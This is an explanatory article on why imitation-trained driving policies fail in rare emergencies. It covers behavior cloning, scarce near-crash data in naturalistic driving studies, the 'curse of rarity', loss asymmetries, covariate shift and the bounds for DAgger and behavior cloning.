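# Why driving policies trained by imitation fail in rare emergencies

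## How a car is taught to drive by imitation

Imitation learning trains a machine to do a task by copying recordings of someone who does it well. For driving, the recordings come from a car fitted with cameras and other sensors and driven by a competent person. Engineers then train a neural network to turn sensor readings into a driving action or a planned path. They call this learned function the policy and the recorded driver the demonstrator. The main attraction is that nobody has to write rules for driving. A list of rules for every road and every road user would never be finished, whereas hours of ordinary driving are fairly cheap to record.

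The most direct method is behavior cloning, which treats driving as supervised learning. In supervised learning, a network receives inputs with their correct answers, and training adjusts it until its own answers come close. Networks that label photographs, for example, learn from labels people have given. Behavior cloning treats whatever the demonstrator did at each moment as the correct answer, even if it was a bad choice.

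### One training example, start to finish

In *End to End Learning for Self-Driving Cars*, Bojarski, Del Testa and colleagues (2016) described a driving system built at the chip maker NVIDIA. Cameras behind the windshield filmed the road while a person drove, and the car's internal data network supplied the steering angle. Each training example paired a single video frame with the steering at that instant. The team recorded steering as 1/r, where r is the turning radius in meters, so that driving straight would be zero instead of infinity.

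Say the driver is in a right-hand bend with a radius of 50 meters, so the target is 0.02. The network, which has about 250,000 adjustable weights, takes in the frame and outputs a number, perhaps 0.015. The loss, a measure of how wrong that output is, is the squared difference between the two numbers, or 0.000025. An algorithm called back-propagation calculates which way a small change to each weight would reduce the loss, and the training program adjusts each weight slightly in that direction. It repeats this over and over with other frames. The NVIDIA team had collected about 72 hours of driving by March 2016, and they trained this network only on the stretches where the driver was keeping to a lane.

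Later systems use more inputs and predict more than steering. The imitation-trained network in *CARLA* (2017), the paper that introduced a widely used driving simulator of that name, also received the car's speed and a route command, and it produced throttle and brake as well as steering. It needed the route command because a picture of a junction does not show which way the demonstrator meant to go. *WOD-E2E* (Xu, Lin and colleagues, 2025) presents a more recent data set from Waymo, the robotaxi company that began as Google's self-driving project. The input is video from eight cameras covering the full circle around the car, its speed and acceleration, its positions over the past four seconds, and a command to go straight, left or right. The target is the path the car actually took over the next five seconds, stored as four points per second. A policy of this kind outputs a path, which an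 ordinary controller converts into steering and pedal commands.

Whatever the format, training looks for the weights that make the average loss over all the recorded moments as small as possible:

$$\theta^{*} = \arg\min_{\theta}\ \frac{1}{N}\sum_{t=1}^{N} \ell\big(\pi_{\theta}(o_t),\, a_t\big)$$

N is the number of recorded moments, o_t is the observation at moment t (images, speed, route), and a_t is what the demonstrator did then. The policy π has weights θ, and π_θ(o_t) is its output for that observation. The loss ℓ compares this output with a_t. "Arg min" means the weights for which the average loss is smallest, and θ* denotes those weights. The choice of ℓ varies. NVIDIA used the squared steering error, while Kieto (2026), in *Imitation Learning for Autonomous Driving in CARLA*, added up separate penalties for throttle, brake and steering.

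This formula has no term for a collision or for leaving the road. It measures only how closely the policy matches the demonstrator's actions, so a steering error of a given size counts the same on an empty road as it does beside a cyclist. The average also covers only situations that the demonstrator got into. Once the policy drives, it will get into others, a mismatch known as covariate shift.

### What the policy receives, and whom it copies

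NVIDIA's network is an example of end-to-end driving, in which one trained network turns sensor data into a planned path or control commands. The traditional alternative is a chain of separate modules that detect objects, predict where they will go, plan a path and follow it.

An imitation policy can also work from the output of a separate perception system. In *ChauffeurNet* (Bansal, Krizhevsky and Ogale, 2018), developed at Waymo, that system drew the scene from above, with other road users as boxes on a map that also showed the lanes, the traffic lights, the speed limit and the intended route. The policy received this drawing and returned a path. It could therefore use all of its training data to learn how to drive rather than what a pedestrian looks like, and the engineers could easily make up new scenes by moving the boxes. When a policy that receives a top-down drawing fails, the policy's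 own inability to recognize objects is an unlikely reason.

The demonstrator need not be human either. Much of the research takes place in the CARLA simulator, where paying people to drive for thousands of hours would be expensive, so researchers usually train the policy to copy a program instead. *LEAD* (Nguyen, Fauth and colleagues, 2025) describes the most common arrangement. A hand-written driving program called PDM-Lite searches the simulator's lane map for a route and adjusts it to avoid stationary obstacles. It then forecasts collisions from the exact position and speed of everything nearby, and brakes if it predicts one. Researchers call the method "learning by cheating" because PDM-Lite reads all this directly from the simulator's memory, while the network that copies it gets only simulated cameras and other sensors. Kieto used a simpler program, CARLA's built-in autopilot, to record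 448 short drives, about 3.3 hours in total.

A program can demonstrate driving consistently and without tiring, but it has only the reflexes and habits written into it, and it has access to information that no driver could have. Results from CARLA are therefore good evidence about imitation as a method, but weaker evidence about what happens when a network copies people.

### Two kinds of test

The easiest way to test a policy is an open-loop test, which shows it recorded driving that it was not trained on and measures how far its outputs are from the demonstrator's actions. The policy's outputs don't affect what it observes next, because every frame comes from the recording. In a closed-loop test, the policy drives in a simulator or on a road, and its actions determine what it observes next. For example, if the car drifts half a meter to the left, the next image is taken from that new position.

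A policy can do well in an open-loop test, where it never controls the car, and still drive badly. Xu and colleagues report in their Waymo paper that other researchers got strong open-loop results on nuScenes, a popular data set, by simply extending the car's past motion, without using the camera images. The usual open-loop score, the average distance between the predicted and recorded paths, has another weakness, especially in emergencies. There may be two sound ways around an obstacle, and a policy that picks the one the recorded driver didn't take gets a worse score. Xu and colleagues therefore had experts grade several possible paths for each critical moment from 0 to 10, and they score a policy by how close it comes to the well-graded ones. This is fairer to a policy that chooses a different sound path, but the test is still open-loop.

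Closed-loop tests need a way to count failures. Bojarski and colleagues counted a simulated human takeover whenever the car strayed more than a meter from the center of the lane, and assigned six seconds to each takeover. CARLA's official measure, the driving score, multiplies the share of the route that the car completed by a penalty factor that starts at 1 and shrinks with every infraction. A car that completes 90% of its route with a penalty factor of 0.5 scores 45 out of 100. Because the penalties multiply, longer routes tend to produce lower scores, so a score is hard to interpret without knowing which benchmark it came from. One version of the network in Nguyen and colleagues' paper scored 89 on a benchmark with routes of about 150 meters and 42 on one with routes of about two kilometers, though the two sets differ in other ways as well, so length is probably not the only reason.

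### The long tail

Driving researchers use "long tail" for the many kinds of situation that are each very rare but together unavoidable, such as a sofa on the freeway or a scooter falling over in front of the car. The term describes how often a situation occurs, not how hard it is to handle. Turning left across heavy oncoming traffic is hard, but a fleet of cars records it every day, so a network can train on thousands of examples. The falling scooter may only require the car to brake, but the data may contain no example of it. Some long-tail situations aren't emergencies, and many are harmless if the car slows down.

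The best public figure for how rarely unusual driving events occur comes from the same Waymo paper. The team ran automatic filters over 6.39 million miles of driving logs to find things like construction zones, debris and vehicles cutting in. The filters kept 6,888 miles, and human reviewers then rejected about 70% of those as not really unusual. That left roughly 0.03% of the total, or one mile in three thousand. The figure depends on what Waymo's staff thought to filter for, and it combines all the categories, so any single kind of event is much rarer. The data set also doesn't cleanly separate rare scenes from hard ones. To show that their scenes are rarer than those in other collections, the team had a language model score them, with instructions that listed complexity and risk alongside rarity.

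### From ALVINN to the systems of 2026

In *ALVINN* (1988), Pomerleau trained a network with 29 hidden units to steer a converted Chevy van at Carnegie Mellon University, and it followed a 400-meter path through a wood at half a meter per second. It learned from 1,200 computer-generated road pictures, with the correct steering calculated from the geometry instead of copied from a driver. Two years later, in *Rapidly Adapting Artificial Neural Networks for Autonomous Navigation*, Pomerleau (1990) had the network learn from a human driver in under five minutes and took the van up to 20 miles per hour. A project called DAVE applied the approach to a radio-controlled car in the early 2000s, but in complex surroundings the car crashed about every 20 meters. *The NVIDIA PilotNet Experiments* (2020) traces NVIDIA's own work back to these two projects, with far more data and computing power producing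 better results. On a typical drive in New Jersey, NVIDIA's 2016 network steered about 98% of the time, excluding lane changes and turns, and it covered ten miles of the Garden State Parkway with no intervention.

Carmakers followed later. Tesla replaced hand-written driving commands with a single network for city streets during 2024 and for highways at the end of September that year, according to Fortune (2025). Nebot and Berrio Perez (2026), in *The Era of End-to-End Autonomy*, describe the shift as industry-wide and include Rivian and NVIDIA. The term "end-to-end" refers to a network's architecture and does not specify how much of its training was imitation.

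In academic work, driving policies mostly get nearly all of their training from imitation. Nguyen and colleagues call imitation the standard approach to end-to-end driving, and their own network, which at the end of 2025 held the best published results on the main public CARLA benchmarks, learned to drive by copying a modified PDM-Lite. The big companies add other methods. NVIDIA's *Alpamayo-R1* (2025) first learns from recorded driving and written explanations of the driver's decisions, and then goes through reinforcement learning (training by reward). Waymo's *Demonstrably Safe AI for Autonomous Driving* (2025) describes training and testing the company's driving software in a closed-loop simulator, with a separate "critic" to judge the driving. By February, Waymo (2026) was reporting billions of miles of this simulated practice. On the road, a second system checks every path that the main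 one proposes against physical limits and traffic law. Waymo (2026) calls this check non-negotiable, and a Waymo executive quoted in Axios' *Waymo says there's no AI shortcut to self-driving* (2026) criticized competitors for relying on single end-to-end systems. Waymo is not a neutral party, but its own design suggests that it would not trust an unchecked network. *A Survey on End-to-End Autonomous Driving Training*, by Xu, Cui and colleagues (2026), describes imitation as a "policy bootstrapper" that gives a policy a good grasp of normal driving, after which other training has to make the policy safe.

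### Good on average, poor in emergencies

That division of labor responds to a recurring pattern. Imitation gets a car to drive decently with surprisingly little data. Kieto observed that the network trained on those 3.3 hours drove around simulated towns for hours without a collision, though it was the only vehicle on the road. NVIDIA's 98% is less impressive than it sounds, because at six seconds per takeover it would mean a person stepping in about every five minutes, but it was still remarkable for 72 hours of data.

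*Alpamayo-R1* notes that end-to-end driving models trained by imitation remain brittle in rare, safety-critical scenes even as models and data sets grow. They can also fail well short of an emergency. The purely imitative version of ChauffeurNet was trained on 30 million examples, equal to about 60 days of non-stop driving, and the top-down drawing meant it didn't have to perceive the scene itself. It still got stuck behind a car parked on a narrow street, or hit it, when it could have edged past.

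It seems odd that the policy fails in emergencies, because the people in the recordings know how to handle them and the right response is often something the policy does many times a day, such as braking. A person who has never seen a scooter fall over in front of the car will still brake for it, but the policy may not, even though it has copied far more driving than that person has ever done.

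## How few emergencies the demonstrations contain and how little they count in training

Driving policies trained by imitation fail in emergencies partly because the recordings contain hardly any. Researchers know roughly how often emergencies happen from recording ordinary people's driving with cameras and sensors for a year or more. *The 100-Car Naturalistic Driving Study* (Dingus, Klauer and colleagues, 2006) followed 241 drivers in and around Washington, DC, for about two million miles. It counted 82 crashes, but most were minor bumps or tire strikes, and the police heard about only 15. It also counted 761 near-crashes, in which someone avoided a crash only by braking, steering or accelerating close to the vehicle's limits.

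A larger study, the second Strategic Highway Research Program (SHRP 2), recorded 3,150 volunteers at six sites across the United States. *Description of the SHRP 2 Naturalistic Database* reports 1,549 crashes and 2,705 near-crashes in 5.5 million trips. The Transportation Research Board's *What is the SHRP 2 Safety Data?* gives the total distance as about 35 million miles, but the Federal Highway Administration's *SHRP2 Safety Fact Sheet* gives 49.5 million, so the rates below are ranges.

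National statistics cover only the more serious events. *Overview of Motor Vehicle Traffic Crashes in 2024* (2026), from NHTSA, the federal road safety agency, reports 39,254 deaths, or 1.19 per 100 million miles, which implies about 3.3 trillion miles of driving. The National Safety Council reports that 10.9 million vehicles were in police-reported crashes that year, so a vehicle was in such a crash about once every 300,000 miles on average.

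| Event | Source | Per million miles | Expected in 100,000 miles |
|---|---|---|---|
| Near-crash | Dingus and colleagues | 380 | 38 |
| Near-crash | SHRP 2 | 55–77 | 5–8 |
| Crash, including minor contact | Dingus and colleagues | 41 | 4 |
| Crash | SHRP 2 | 31–44 | 3–4 |
| Vehicle in a police-reported crash | National Safety Council, NHTSA | 3.3 | 0.3 |
| Vehicle in a fatal crash | National Safety Council, NHTSA | 0.017 | 0.002 |

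A hundred thousand miles is a realistic size for a training set. In *Imitation Is Not Enough*, Lu, Fu and colleagues (2022) trained policies at Waymo on slightly more than that from a fleet in San Francisco. If the fleet had driven like the people in these studies, its recordings would contain between five and 38 near-crashes and probably no crash serious enough for a police report. Many public data sets are much smaller. The survey of training methods by Xu and colleagues lists one, OpenScene, at a little over 120 hours. It should contain about two near-crashes at the 100-Car rate and most likely none at the SHRP 2 rate.

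The two near-crash rates differ by a factor of five or more, and neither is a national average. Dingus and colleagues oversampled young and high-mileage drivers in a busy urban area to catch as many crashes as possible. *Naturalistic Driving Study*, a comparison with national data, points out that the SHRP 2 sample doesn't represent the country's drivers either. The counts also depend on which moments the software flagged for human review.

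Even 38 near-crashes would include different kinds of emergency, so a policy would have few examples of some kinds to learn from. Half of the near-crashes in the 100-Car data were conflicts with the vehicle ahead. In two million miles, only six involved a pedestrian and six an object in the road. At that rate, 100,000 miles would contain 0.3 near-crashes with a pedestrian on average, so a data set of that size would probably have none.

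### Careful drivers leave even more out

A company that records driving for a policy to copy has good reason to choose careful drivers, who have fewer emergencies. In the 100-Car data, about a quarter of the drivers had at most one near-crash, while 18% had 13 or more. Hiring from the first group gives the policy better driving to copy but removes most of the examples of drivers escaping a crash.

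Some emergencies are missing from the demonstrations altogether, because careful drivers avoid the situations that lead to them. A driver who always stays two seconds behind the car ahead never shows what to do with half a second, and one who slows down well before a blind corner never shows how to stop for a child standing just behind it. The recordings used to train ChauffeurNet contained no collisions. Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) point out in *Reinforcing End-to-End Autonomous Driving Safety via Negative-Aware Planning* that demonstrations contain plenty of successful maneuvers but few failures or recoveries, so a policy gets little information about where safe driving ends.

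A policy that copies careful drivers' two-second following gap will need to take evasive action less often. But it can't prevent the emergencies that other people cause, and it will cause some itself through errors a careful driver wouldn't have made.

### How well people react

People escape from most of the emergencies they get into. The 100-Car data contain about 50 near-crashes for every police-reported crash. Dingus and colleagues describe every near-crash as a driver successfully performing an evasive maneuver, but that driver isn't always the one being recorded. Their definition also counts maneuvers by another vehicle, a pedestrian, a cyclist or an animal. In 70 of the near-crashes the conflict was with a vehicle behind, and in many of those the other driver presumably had to brake. A policy that copies the recorded driver in those cases learns nothing about how to escape.

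When the recorded driver does react, the reaction is often late. In 65% of near-crashes and almost 80% of crashes, the driver looked away from the road ahead just before the conflict began. Inattention contributed to 93% of the collisions with a vehicle in front. In 86% of those collisions, the gap was more than two seconds when the event started, which would have given many of the drivers time to brake if they had been looking.

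Behavior cloning copies these lapses along with everything else. Suppose a driver glances at a phone while the car ahead stops, and looks up a second later. For that second, the training data pair a picture of a stopped car with the action "keep going". If the policy gets only road-facing video, nothing in its inputs distinguishes this lapse from competent driving.

Some reactions are also wrong. One driver in the study swerved right to avoid the vehicle ahead, grazed its rear corner and hit a telephone pole. People may do worse in unfamiliar emergencies, too. The team recorded 380 near-crashes and 15 crashes in conflicts with a vehicle ahead, but six near-crashes and nine crashes in conflicts with objects and obstacles. The counts for objects and obstacles are small, though, and five of those nine crashes were slight contacts that some drivers may have accepted.

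The attention figures show where people looked, which is only indirect evidence of how well they braked or steered after seeing the danger. Still, the figures support the view of Lu and colleagues that human driving data for dangerous scenes can be "scarce and sub-optimal". It is hard to fix both problems by choosing different drivers, because attentive professionals would probably react better but would also have fewer emergencies.

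### The curse of rarity

Even if a data set contains a few dozen good escapes from emergencies, they will have little influence on what the policy learns. Liu and Feng (2022) explain why in *"Curse of rarity" for autonomous vehicles* by looking at how training adjusts the weights.

The result of back-propagation for one example is called a gradient. At each step, the training program averages the gradients from a batch of examples and adjusts the weights accordingly:

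$$\hat{\mu} = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} X_i$$

Here n is the number of examples in the batch and X_i is the gradient from example i. Liu and Feng divide the examples into normal and critical ones, with the critical ones making up a small share p. They assume that the gradients from normal examples cancel out on average. Under that assumption, anything the policy can still learn must come from the critical examples.

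Now compare two ways to estimate the average gradient. One uses all the examples as they are. The other replaces every normal example's gradient with zero, which is what it averages to anyway. Both estimates are correct on average, but the first is much noisier. If gradients are typically about as large for normal examples as for critical ones, then

$$\mathrm{Var}(\text{all examples}) \;\geq\; \frac{1}{p}\,\mathrm{Var}(\text{critical examples only})$$

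When p is one in a million, a value Liu and Feng use for illustration, the variance is at least a million times larger. The useful signal is present, but the normal examples obscure it.

If one video frame in 100,000 comes from an emergency and each training batch contains 1,000 frames chosen at random, about 99 batches in 100 contain no emergency frame. The remaining batch typically contains just one. That frame's gradient makes up a thousandth of the batch average, while the other 999 gradients push the weights in directions unrelated to emergencies.

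The factor of 1/p is probably too pessimistic for a real training run, because its two assumptions are unlikely to hold at the same time. Normal and critical examples are most likely to produce equally large gradients at the start of training, when the network is bad at everything. But normal gradients cancel out only later, once the network has mostly learned routine driving, and by then they are also smaller. An emergency that the policy gets badly wrong can produce a large gradient at that stage, which partly makes up for its rarity. Rarity still hinders learning from emergencies, but by an uncertain amount.

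Liu and Feng distinguish this problem from the better-known "curse of dimensionality", where data become sparse because the number of possible inputs grows so fast with the number of variables. Deep learning handles high-dimensional inputs such as images fairly well, but it needs informative examples. Liu and Feng note that researchers mostly test methods for unbalanced data where common cases outnumber rare ones by about a hundred to one. In driving, the ratio may be a million to one.

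Liu and Feng list training only on critical examples as a possible solution, but someone has to decide which examples are critical. Crashes alone aren't enough, because training also requires near-misses that ended well for comparison. Even a recording of a crash is mostly ordinary driving until the last few seconds.

Emergencies are difficult to find automatically. Dingus and colleagues tried to define near-crashes from measurements such as speed, distance and braking, but the car's motion in a near-crash was virtually identical to its motion in many harmless situations, so people had to check the video. The SHRP 2 team ran a dozen detection algorithms over all the trips, and staff then verified the results by hand.

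Learned detectors face the same imbalance. Bai, Yang and colleagues (2024) observe in *Accurately Predicting Probabilities of Safety-Critical Rare Events for Intelligent Systems* that existing methods for predicting dangerous events tend either to be too cautious or to miss them. It is hard to avoid both errors when the events are so rare. If one frame in 100,000 is critical and a detector classifies 99% of frames of each kind correctly, it raises about a thousand false alarms for every emergency it finds. Raising the threshold reduces false alarms but also makes the detector miss more emergencies.

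Removing too much routine driving from the training data can also make a policy worse. Lu and colleagues trained a classifier to estimate how likely a recorded scene was to end in a collision or near-miss when an existing planner drove it again in simulation. Behavior cloning did best when trained on only the hardest 10% of scenes by this estimate. When trained on only the hardest 1%, which still contained 40,000 ten-second segments, it did significantly worse than on the full data set. They attribute this to imitation needing a lot of data, because nothing else in the training specifies what good driving is.

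Some policies trained by imitation get worse as their data set grows, which the rarity of emergencies alone can't explain. For imitation, then, Liu and Feng go too far when they call rarity, together with the complexity of driving, the root cause of the safety problem in autonomous driving.

### What a low average error guarantees

Even without any assumptions about gradients, one can show that a policy with an excellent average may be useless in emergencies. Let p be the share of frames that come from emergencies, and let ε be the probability that the policy's output is wrong on a randomly chosen frame. "Wrong" can mean any error large enough to matter. The average is made up of two parts:

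$$\varepsilon = p\,e_{\text{emergency}} + (1-p)\,e_{\text{routine}}$$

where the two e's are the error probabilities within emergencies and within routine driving. The routine part can't be negative, so the emergency part can't be larger than the whole:

$$p\,e_{\text{emergency}} \leq \varepsilon \quad\Longrightarrow\quad e_{\text{emergency}} \leq \frac{\varepsilon}{p}$$

The naturalistic studies give a rough estimate of p. Assuming the driver's response matters for three seconds in each near-crash, those seconds make up about 15 millionths of the driving time in the 100-Car data and 2 millionths in SHRP 2. A value of p = 0.00001, or 10 frames in a million, is within that range.

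If a policy is wrong on one frame in a thousand, ε = 0.001 and the bound is 0.001 / 0.00001 = 100. This provides no information, because a probability can never exceed 1. The policy could be wrong on every emergency frame and still have this average error rate, and those failures would account for 1% of its errors.

To guarantee an error probability below 10% in emergencies, ε would have to be below 0.1 × 0.00001 = 0.000001, or one wrong frame in a million. This is a thousandth of the example policy's error rate.

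If the policy were wrong in every emergency, correcting all of those errors would improve the average by 0.00001, about as much as making 1% fewer mistakes in routine driving. Training that minimizes the average gives these two improvements equal weight, and the second is usually much easier to make because routine driving provides so many examples to learn from.

The bound describes the worst case, in which the errors are concentrated in emergencies, so none of this proves that a policy will fail in them. If the errors were spread evenly over all frames, the policy would be wrong on only one emergency frame in a thousand. Where a real policy falls between those extremes can't be determined from the average. It depends on how well the policy generalizes, for example on whether braking for thousands of cars has taught it to brake for a falling scooter.

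Testing the policy directly on emergencies can show whether it handles them, but randomly recorded driving contains few emergencies to test it on. Suppose a test set of 100,000 miles contains eight near-crashes and the policy handles all of them. A policy that fails in 31% of emergencies would still handle all eight about one time in 20. The test therefore needs emergencies that someone has sought out or constructed.

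### When a small error is a dangerous one

So far we have treated each output as either right or wrong, but real training uses a graded loss. A loss based on distance from the demonstrator's path can be a poor measure of danger.

Braking is the simplest example. Suppose a truck has broken down in the lane and the human driver stops 1.5 meters behind it. One policy plans to stop two meters earlier, which leaves a safe gap of 3.5 meters. Another plans to stop two meters later and hits the truck. The squared error is 4 in both cases. *DriveDPO* (Shang, Chen and colleagues, 2025) identifies this symmetry as a basic safety problem of imitation, because in emergency braking, running past the human's path can cause a collision, while falling short of it tends to be safe.

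Because of this symmetry, training also doesn't teach the policy to leave a margin for its own imprecision. Suppose its stopping point varies along a bell curve with a standard deviation of two meters. The average squared error is smallest when the curve is centered on the human's stopping point, but the car then hits the truck more than one time in five. A person who knew their braking was this imprecise would aim to stop much earlier, but a policy that did so would have a larger squared error.

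A path can also be very close to the human's and still be unsafe. Zhang and colleagues searched a library of about 16,000 possible paths for ones that were between 0.3 and one meter from the human's path on average but scored zero in NAVSIM, a test based on recorded traffic. They found at least one for 86% of their training scenes. Not every one of these paths would have ended in a crash, because NAVSIM scores paths by fixed rules and the other traffic in it doesn't react to the car. But the result shows that closeness to the demonstrator's path is weak evidence of safety, even in ordinary scenes.

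Distance losses also cause trouble when there is more than one good answer. Imagine an obstacle in the middle of the road with equal space on both sides. In the recordings, half of the drivers pass it two meters to the left and half pass it two meters to the right. If a policy outputs a single sideways position a, with the obstacle at zero, its average squared error is

$$\tfrac{1}{2}(a-2)^2 + \tfrac{1}{2}(a+2)^2 = a^2 + 4$$

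This loss is smallest at a = 0, where it is 4 and the car drives straight into the obstacle. Either of the swerves that people made has a loss of 8, so by this measure hitting the obstacle is better than avoiding it. Using the absolute error doesn't solve the problem, because every position between the two swerves then has the same loss, including the one in the middle.

The scene often contains a reason to swerve one way rather than the other, such as a car in the left lane, and a policy can learn to use that information if it has enough examples. With only a handful, it may not learn to do so, and then it averages left and right swerves that it should have treated as separate responses.

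### Policies that predict several paths

Many newer policies don't have to average in this way, because they can represent several possible paths at once. The policy in DriveDPO chooses from a fixed menu of paths, which Shang and colleagues made by clustering recorded human paths and taking one representative from each cluster. The network gives each path a probability, and the car follows the most likely one. If passing on the left gets 50% and passing on the right gets 49%, the car goes left. Other policies, including the one that Zhang and colleagues build on, turn random noise into a path, so different noise can lead to a different path.

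Choosing from a menu of paths is a good way to avoid the averaged swerve, but the menu has to include the right maneuver. Clusters represent common ways of driving, so a violent swerve that appears a few times in millions of recordings may not get its own cluster. Engineers can use a larger menu or add such paths by hand, but the policy still needs examples of emergencies to learn when to choose them.

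Poor human reactions also cause problems. Suppose that in recordings of similar scenes, 30% of drivers swerved left, 30% swerved right, and 40% noticed the obstacle too late and continued straight. A policy that reproduces these probabilities perfectly and follows the most likely path will drive into the obstacle, even though it hasn't averaged the drivers' paths. DriveDPO addresses this by adding safety scores to the training, which is then no longer pure imitation.

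A policy that can produce several different paths also won't necessarily do so. When Zhang and colleagues had a policy generate eight paths for the same scene, the average distance between two of them was two centimeters, too little to offer a real choice between left and right. They describe this as a diagnostic check under one set of sampling conditions, so it may not hold for other policies.

One likely reason is that a recording contains only one path for each scene. If the driver went left, there is no recording of that driver going right instead. To learn that both were possible, a policy has to combine many similar scenes in which different people made different choices. A large data set has thousands of such scenes for a junction or a slow truck, but drivers in the 100-Car study had only six near-crashes involving an object in the road in two million miles.

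## How small errors take the car outside its training data

Emergencies are missing from the recordings because they seldom happen. The recordings also lack situations that the demonstrator drives too well to get into. A policy can get into these through its own small mistakes, even on an empty road.

A car is traveling in the middle of a straight lane at 15 meters per second (34 miles per hour) when the policy steers slightly wrong, leaving the car pointed one degree to the left. The angle is hardly visible, but it moves the car sideways 26 centimeters every second, so after two seconds the car is half a meter from the center. The left lane line is now closer than in almost all recorded frames, because the demonstrator corrected such drifts while they were still small. The policy has had little training on images like this, so its next steering error is likely to be larger. If that error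 also turns the car left, the camera will produce views that are absent from the demonstrations, and the policy's output may be close to arbitrary.

This is called covariate shift ("covariate" is a statistical term for an input variable). The mix of views changes, but the right action for each view stays the same.

More recordings of the same good driving don't necessarily help. Ross, Gordon and Bagnell (2011), in *A Reduction of Imitation Learning and Structured Prediction to No-Regret Online Learning*, trained a simple steering program on laps driven by a person in a racing game where the kart can fall off the track. Each lap gave about 1,000 training examples, but adding laps didn't reduce the number of falls, because the laps were nearly all alike and contained little about recovering from a mistake. The team also trained a policy to play Super Mario Bros. by copying a planning program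 that always jumped well before it reached an obstacle. The copy often got stuck right against an obstacle because it had no example of jumping from that position.

### How fast the cost can grow

Ross and Bagnell (2010), in *Efficient Reductions for Imitation Learning*, showed that the damage from such errors can grow with the square of the length of the drive. Suppose a drive consists of T decisions, each with a penalty between 0 and 1, such as 1 whenever the car is outside its lane and 0 otherwise. Let ε_t be the probability that the policy's action at decision t differs from the demonstrator's, in the situations the demonstrator gets into, and let ε be the average of ε_t over the drive.

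Until its first mistake, the policy has done exactly what the demonstrator would have done, so it is still in the demonstrator's situations. The probability that the first mistake comes at decision t is therefore at most ε_t. Now assume the worst, which is that the car never recovers and every decision from then on costs 1. There are T − t + 1 of those, so

$$J(\pi) - J(\pi^{*}) \;\leq\; \sum_{t=1}^{T} \varepsilon_t\,(T-t+1) \;\leq\; T\sum_{t=1}^{T}\varepsilon_t \;=\; T^{2}\varepsilon$$

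where J is the expected total cost of a drive, π is the policy and π* is the demonstrator. The second step rounds the number of remaining decisions up to T, which is accurate only if the mistakes all come at the start. If they are equally likely throughout, the sum is about half as large.

A one-minute drive at ten decisions a second has T = 600 decisions. If the policy differs from the demonstrator on one decision in a thousand, the bound is 0.001 × 600² = 360 decisions, so the car could spend up to 36 seconds outside its lane. If each mistake affected only the moment in which it happened, the total would be 0.6 decisions, or 0.06 seconds. For a two-minute drive, the bound is 1,440 decisions, which is more than the 1,200 in the drive and therefore sets no limit.

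Ross and colleagues note that the bound is tight, meaning that in some tasks the extra cost does grow this fast. Ordinary lane-keeping probably isn't one of them, because a car that has drifted half a meter can usually steer back. Kieto saw a cloned policy leave the lane or even the road in simulation and then return, although nobody had trained it on recoveries. Its data came close to showing one only at the start of each recorded drive, when the car was up to 25 centimeters and three degrees off. Kieto didn't measure how often the policy recovered, and the simulator's map always gave it the position of the lane ahead, which camera images alone wouldn't. But the policy drove for hours, making 72,000 decisions an hour, which would be very unlikely if every mistake were permanent.

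### DAgger and mistakes that can't be undone

If the policy gets into situations that the demonstrator never showed, one remedy is to ask the demonstrator about those situations. Ross and colleagues turned this into a method called DAgger, short for dataset aggregation:

1. The demonstrator drives, and engineers train a first policy on the recording.
2. The policy drives, and the demonstrator gives the right action for each situation it gets into.
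3. The engineers add these answers to all the earlier data and train a new policy on the whole set.
4. They repeat steps 2 and 3, and finally keep the policy that does best in validation.

In the early rounds, the demonstrator can also make some of the decisions so that a poor policy doesn't fill the data with useless situations. In the Mario game, for instance, the early policies produced many examples of Mario standing in front of the same obstacle. In the racing game, the kart almost never fell off the track after five rounds and never did after 15.

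DAgger also comes with a better bound. Let ε now be the error rate in the situations that the policy itself gets into. Let u be the most that a single wrong action can add to the cost of the rest of the drive if the demonstrator takes over immediately afterward. The proof replaces the demonstrator's decisions with the policy's one at a time. Each replacement adds at most u, and only when the two disagree, so T replacements add at most

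$$J(\pi) - J(\pi^{*}) \leq u\,T\,\varepsilon$$

If the demonstrator can undo any mistake within five decisions, u is 5 and the bound for the one-minute example is 5 × 600 × 0.001 = 3 decisions instead of 360. But if a mistake can spoil the whole drive, u is as large as T, and the bound is T²ε again.

The value of u is small for drift in an empty lane but can be very large in an emergency. If a policy brakes half a second too late at 15 meters per second, the car loses 7.5 meters of stopping distance, and after that even an excellent driver may be unable to avoid the crash. Mistakes in the racing game had unusually mild consequences because the game put a fallen kart back in the middle of the track.

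The demonstrator's answer is also hardest to get in emergencies, because the policy has to be in one first. At the near-crash rates from the naturalistic studies, collecting 100 near-crashes would take between about 260,000 and 1.8 million miles of supervised driving. A new policy makes new mistakes, so the next round would need more driving. Each time, the supervisor would have to either let the policy continue, which puts people at risk, or take over and never find out where the policy's action would have led.

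A team can stage emergencies on a test track with dummies, but only the ones it thinks of. In a simulator, a program can easily demonstrate how to respond without anyone getting hurt, but the policy then learns the program's reactions instead of a human driver's. Bansal and colleagues looked for a method for ChauffeurNet that didn't require putting demonstrators in new situations.

### When longer drives don't have to be worse

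For more than a decade, the T² in the bound was a standard argument for methods like DAgger. Foster, Block and Misra (2024), in *Is Behavior Cloning All You Need?*, showed that behavior cloning with the logarithmic loss can avoid it under certain conditions. For each action the demonstrator took, this loss is log(1/p), where p is the probability the policy gave to that action. Added up over a drive, the loss measures how probable the policy makes the entire recorded sequence of actions.

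Their analysis uses the share of whole drives in which the policy departs from the demonstrator at least once, rather than the average error per decision. If the total penalty for a drive is at most R, the policy's average penalty exceeds the demonstrator's by at most R times that share. For a one-minute drive, R is 600 decisions, so if 1% of drives contain a departure, the limit is six decisions. For drives twice as long, the limit is 12 if the share is still 1%.

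The share can stay the same because it depends mainly on how many drives the data contain, not on how long they are. For a finite set Π of candidate policies, the bound is

$$J(\pi^{*}) - J(\hat{\pi}) \;\leq\; 8R\,\frac{\log(2|\Pi|/\delta)}{n}$$

Here J stands for reward instead of cost, so the order is reversed, and R is the largest possible total reward. The number of recorded drives is n, |Π| is the number of candidate policies, and δ is the probability that an unlucky set of recordings makes the bound fail. If the reward depends only on whether the drive ended well, R is 1 and the bound no longer depends on the length of the drive.

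This requires three things:

- The policy uses the same weights at every moment, which is normal for driving networks.
- One of the candidates reproduces the demonstrator exactly.
- The demonstrator always does the same thing in the same situation.

Human drivers don't always act the same way in the same situation, so the number of recorded drives needed can again grow with T², the square of the drive's length. Probably no candidate policy matches human driving exactly either, and the length of the drive can then multiply the remaining error.

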